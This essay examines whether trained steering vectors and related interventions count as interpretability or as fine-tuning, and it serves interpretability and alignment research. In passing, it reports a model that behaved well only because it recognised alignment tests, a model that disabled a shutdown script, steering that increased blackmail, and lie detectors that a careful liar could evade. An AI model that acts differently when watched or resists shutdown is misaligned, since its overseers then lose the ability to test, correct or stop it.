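A stricter rule counts an intervention as interpretability only if none of its parameters were trained by gradient descent. Whole-state patching and mean-difference vectors pass, but DAS, probes and sparse autoencoders fail, so the rule would exclude much of existing interpretability research.

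The rule also depends on how a researcher arrived at a vector and not on what the vector is. Let μ₊ be the average hidden state on polite texts and μ₋ the average on rude ones. Gradient descent on the loss

½|v|² − v·(μ₊ − μ₋)

ends at v = μ₊ − μ₋, because that is where the gradient, v − (μ₊ − μ₋), is zero. Starting from zero with a step size of one, it gets there in a single step. The result is the mean-difference vector, and nobody could tell from the numbers whether a researcher had averaged or trained.

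Researchers can also fit a vector to the behaviour they want without gradients. In AXBENCH, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each vector and kept the one whose replies the judge scored highest, so even the mean-difference vectors were partly tuned on outputs. (They tested the chosen strength on separate instructions.)

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes a well-known use of an averaged vector in Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had not misbehaved in any of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When the auditors subtracted a vector for this awareness, made from a single pair of contrasting prompts, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent. The essay classes this as work with "model internals but not interpretability", because the vector was used mainly for control.

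*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation* (2025) uses a looser version of the criterion. It describes steering as control that needs no additional training "directly on target outputs", which allows for vectors learned in other ways. This is closer to the difference that matters, which is where the training signal comes from.

### What the objective refers to

Under the fourth criterion, gradient training is acceptable if the loss refers only to the network's own states or to counterfactual outputs, which are the outputs predicted by a hypothesis about the network. If the loss rewards behaviour somebody wants, the method is fine-tuning. Only this one of the five method criteria separates DAS from LoReFT.

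In the sentence about Mary and John, DAS trains a subspace so that, after the copy, GPT-2 answers "John", the name the hypothesis predicts. An engineer could train LoReFT to produce the same answer, and both losses would be −log p("John"). One difference is that DAS uses "John" as the label because the hypothesis predicts it. If the hypothesis is false, that difference disappears, because the label is then just an output the experimenter asked for, as in the invented rule about women and plural verbs. DAS also has to copy its values from a real run, which limits what training can add. But the copied values can still affect the output through an unusual pathway, as the disputed MLP direction in GPT-2 showed.

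The vector trained without a target behaviour easily meets the criterion. One reader of *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* welcomed the search as a way to discover abilities without "teaching" them to the model. The objective contains no examples of Python code, so if a vector makes the model write Python, the knowledge of Python must have come from the frozen network. Such a vector is therefore better evidence of a latent ability than one trained on code.

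Another reader objected that these vectors can also push hidden states outside their normal range. The search's inventor found that random vectors of the same length usually only rephrased the reply. This shows that later layers respond differently to the learned directions than to random ones, but it doesn't answer the objection.

*Unsupervised Discovery of Steering Vectors* makes the distinction between vectors and weight changes even less clear. Its author trained 20 LoRAs on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, also without a target behaviour. Five of them corresponded to interpretable steering vectors that the author could extract by averaging differences in hidden states, while the other 15 did not.

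Tuning a vector into the weights shows that the criterion is too broad. An engineer computes an honesty vector by averaging, then trains the weights to raise the cosine between the hidden states and that vector. The loss depends only on the network's own states, not on its replies, but the engineer has still changed the weights to make the model more honest.

### Editing only features named in advance

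A researcher can also limit training to parts of the network that already have names. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, which approximates a hidden state as

h = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + e

Each dᵢ is the direction of one feature, fᵢ is how active that feature is on the current token, and e is everything else. Training then sets one multiplier gᵢ for each feature:

h → h + (g₁ − 1)f₁d₁ + (g₂ − 1)f₂d₂ + …

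A multiplier of 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the feature and 2 doubles it. After training, the researcher can see which features training strengthened or weakened. If training on courteous replies strengthens a feature labelled "formal letters", that fits its label. If it mostly changes features labelled "chemistry", either the labels are poor or the training data contained something unexpected. A researcher can therefore use the method to check the labels or to audit a dataset. If this kind of training never achieved much, that would suggest that the features don't capture what the task needs.

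The form of the edit determines how much the restriction rules out. If 50 features are active on a token, multipliers can move its hidden state only within the span of those 50 directions. But if the engineer trains a fixed amount to add along each of 32,000 directions in a 2,304-dimensional space, the directions almost certainly span the whole space, so the edit can add any steering vector despite the restriction.

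A better test would use a short list of features. The experimenter could name ten politeness features before training, let training change only those, and compare the result with training on ten random features that are about as active. The result would support the labels only if training the named features made the model polite and training the random ones did not.

However, the criterion is too narrow to serve as a definition. Whole-state patching involves no named features. DAS starts with a named variable but has to search for its direction. *Unsupervised Discovery of Steering Vectors* points out that researchers often find an honesty or politeness vector only because they were looking for one. Requiring names in advance would encourage more of this.

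Google DeepMind's team, by contrast, values interventions with effects that researchers weren't searching for. In one project it supervised, researchers found sparse-autoencoder features that seemed to mark whether a model knew facts about a person or place. Steering with these features changed whether the model answered or said "I don't know". The team notes that there are many ways to cheat and find a vector that interferes with that phrase, but it found this result interesting because the researchers had searched for the features without reference to refusing to answer.

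Named features can also guide ordinary fine-tuning. A method called CAFT is meant for cases where every training example contains a misleading cue that nobody can remove from the data. During fine-tuning, engineers erase the hidden-state subspace for the unwanted concept so that the model doesn't learn to rely on it. Researchers have used CAFT to prevent emergent misalignment. The method depends on interpretability research, but its product is a fine-tuned model.

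### A claim about the original model that could have failed

Under the remaining criterion, an experiment counts as interpretability, whatever its method, if the researcher draws a conclusion about the unmodified model and the experiment could have shown that conclusion to be false. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a related definition in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They require explanations to be about the model itself, to refer to things that really exist in it, to give causes and mechanisms, and to be falsifiable.

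This criterion handles the pairs on which the other criteria fail. Folding a vector into a bias doesn't change the classification, because the claim and the evidence stay the same. LoReFT is fine-tuning when an engineer uses it to report a benchmark score, but it could be part of an experiment if she predicted beforehand that only certain layers would work. Tuning a vector into the weights could test whether the model's honesty depends on that direction, if the researcher compares it with tuning in other directions.

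The criterion is meaningful only when the experiment would probably fail if the claim were false. A researcher who allows any invertible map can match a network to any algorithm for its task, so such a match doesn't test whether the network uses that algorithm, however carefully she words her claim.

The criterion also includes research that doesn't examine a model's internals. The DeepMind team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script while working on mathematics problems. After reading the model's written reasoning, the team suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When the prompt stated that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. The team's claim was refutable and concerned the unmodified model, but they tested it only by changing the prompt. The team's own definition handles such cases by asking separately whether work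 uses model internals and whether its purpose is understanding, and it counts work as mechanistic interpretability only if both are true.

The Sonnet audit is harder to place than the team's classification suggests. The vector was for control, but the auditors used it to conclude that the original model had behaved well in the tests partly because it recognised them. That conclusion could have failed, since the rate of misbehaviour might have stayed at zero, so it needs the controls of an experiment. The DeepMind team notes that the vector might itself contain something related to misbehaviour, which could have caused what the auditors observed. The team doubts that this happened but calls it important to check.

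### Where the creators of these methods draw the line

*ReFT* calls its method fine-tuning in its title and compares it with LoRA in its experiments, but it also claims to contribute to interpretability. It argues that if a low-rank edit can make a base model follow instructions, then a linear subspace spread across many neurons can control a vast number of tasks. The paper calls this a serious challenge to research that interprets neurons one at a time.

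The best reply to this argument is in the same paper, which acknowledges that the method's power may come from creating new causal pathways or strengthening existing ones. If the pathways are new, the result supports only the claim that the method can control the model.

AXBENCH, which shares several authors with the LoReFT paper, classes LoReFT as a fine-tuning baseline and the plain trained steering vector as an interpretability method. Both minimise the same language-modelling loss on the same kind of replies, so the objective can't explain the different labels. The interpretability methods all supply one direction per concept, which researchers can use both to detect the concept in a text and to steer the model. This requirement is useful because it links the concept a direction detects to the effect it has when used for steering. But detection was easy in this benchmark. On a scale where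 guessing gives 0.5, the plain trained vector scored 0.912 and a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) write in *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* that most steering relies on the hypothesis that models represent many human concepts as directions. This is probably why steering looks like interpretability even when it is only a control method. But relying on the hypothesis doesn't test it, and a vector can work even if the hypothesis is wrong.

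### Why steer a model instead of training it?

Some researchers find steering naive because engineers who want a certain behaviour could improve the data or the reward and train for it directly. Defenders answer that the model may already have a concept for a change that an engineer can't express in a prompt or a dataset. Forming these concepts took an enormous amount of computation, and using them may be the cleanest way to change the model's behaviour.

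This argument suits vectors built from identified features better than vectors built from contrasting prompts, since the prompts are a small dataset. One could answer that averaging leaves less freedom than gradient training on the same prompts, so the resulting vector may be closer to a concept the model already has. But a vector's success doesn't establish that it matches such a concept.

A model might behave well in training only because it expects to be tested, and more training on good behaviour would then reinforce the pretence. A vector might instead change the underlying motive. The Sonnet audit shows why training data may not be enough. The DeepMind team says realistic tests are very hard to write, partly because the model can recognise text written by a language model. But the argument for using a vector holds only if it represents the motive and not just its outward signs.

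Critics of steering ask its advocates to specify which problem they are solving and which methods they allow for comparison. A company can already show its model good answers and then train it on human ratings, repeating this as the model's behaviour changes. Steering might need fewer examples than this, which helps when good behaviour is rare or careful labels are expensive. Or it might generalise better, so that engineers could label easy cases and rely on the result in cases too hard for people to judge. An experiment that gives both methods a handful of examples tests only how many examples they need, so it isn't evidence of better generalisation. The critics would also be surprised if steering added much to a model already trained extensively on the same goal, unless the steering vector brought in information that the training data lacked.

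AXBENCH compared steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning, as critics had asked, and found that prompting and fine-tuning outperformed nearly all the steering methods. This result is about how well the methods control a model, so a method that did worse can still be useful for studying one.

### Judging interpretability by its usefulness

The DeepMind team goes further and would judge interpretability research by whether it helps with objective tasks. Its main example is its own work on sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024 it measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed hidden states and how few features they needed. The team says it learned little from these numbers because nobody knew how much error was acceptable. It learned more by testing its prediction that a probe built on a few interpretable features would generalise better to new kinds of text, and the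 prediction turned out to be mostly false. It also found autoencoders useful for discovering unexpected things about a model.

The proposal is broader than a demand for practical tools, since the task may be to find a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model or to predict what an intervention will do. The team wants new methods to be compared with simpler ones, and explanations to yield nontrivial predictions. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues likewise propose judging research by whether its insights lead to decisions and interventions outside interpretability. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts answers doubts about the field's practical value partly by pointing out that causal abstraction, the theory behind DAS, has improved steering. This is fair evidence that ideas from interpretability can lead to good engineering,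 but it doesn't show that the engineered adapter explains the model.

Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defends the older goal of fully understanding how networks work. He compares a fix that nobody understands to repairing software by changing settings until it runs again. The fix may stop working at any time, and nobody will know why. Someone who understands why a method works is more likely to know which changes would break it. This matters especially for trained interventions, since two vectors can score equally well on current test prompts but change the output through different mechanisms.

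One reply to Gao is that full understanding is impossible, because a model contains too much detail for anyone to understand, and any part left out could invalidate the explanation. If researchers settle for partial explanations, the ambitious programme becomes hard to distinguish from the pragmatic one. Gao writes that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures devised so far, but he sees steady progress on less strict ones.

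*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns against confusing better scores with better understanding. An intervention can improve a safety score without teaching researchers anything about the model, and a real discovery can lose to a simple baseline. If researchers keep only the projects that improve scores, they will tend to stop asking what they have learned. The DeepMind team partly addresses this by allowing projects that aim at understanding, but the evidence it prefers doesn't always show understanding. It considers "steering with this vector increases blackmail" better validation than an interpretable-looking feature. The steering result is harder to fake, but on its own it supports a claim about control of the steered model.

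Tasks can also mislead when a method does well for the wrong reason. The team gives the example of a lie detector that does well because it notices phrases such as "I should lie now" and would miss a more careful liar. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a sympathetic review of the essay, similarly warns that the harder researchers optimise a substitute task, the further it may drift from their real goal. Trained interventions are especially exposed to this risk because gradient descent optimises them for the substitute task.

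In the discussion of the essay, other readers objected that people who make the greatest discoveries can rarely say in advance what those discoveries will be good for, and that Newton and Darwin could not have. The team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity but thinks too many already do.

### What a reader expects under each name

The name affects which tests readers will look for. If a paper presents a trained vector as fine-tuning, readers will expect comparisons with LoRA and prompting on the same data, and scores on unrelated tasks to reveal side effects. They should also ask how the settings were chosen. *ReFT* criticizes many papers on efficient fine-tuning for choosing settings based on test results, which inflates their scores.

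When a paper presents the same vector as interpretability, readers instead ask whether a random vector of the same length has the effect, what copying the whole hidden state does, and whether the training would have succeeded for a false hypothesis. A paper can avoid half of the tests by calling its work only interpretability or only fine-tuning, and AXBENCH and DAS studies show how differently researchers can treat closely related objects. It is reasonable to choose the tests based on the paper's claims. The experimenter with the politeness vector needs the engineering comparisons if she says it is a good way to make a model polite, and the scientific controls if she says the model uses that direction.

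A steered model needs to go through its safety tests again, as a fine-tuned one would. Folding the steering vector into the weights would give exactly the same outputs, and everyone would then agree that the model had changed. The name can also give a false impression of safety, as can the statement "We have not changed the weights", because readers may assume that earlier safety tests still apply.

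The word "interpretability" can suggest an even stronger assurance, that somebody has looked inside the model and knows why it behaves well. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* raises the possibility that ambitious interpretability could one day guarantee that a model is reporting its beliefs honestly, and the question of what pragmatic interpretability could offer instead. None of the methods discussed here, including a vector that raises an honesty score, offers such a guarantee.

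Using an interpretability tool as a training target can destroy its value as evidence. Suppose an engineer finds a direction in a model's hidden states that separates honest replies from dishonest ones, then trains the weights until the hidden states line up with it. The hidden states will then indicate honesty whether the model has become more honest or has only learned to produce that reading. To find out which, she would need a different measure of honesty that was not used in training.
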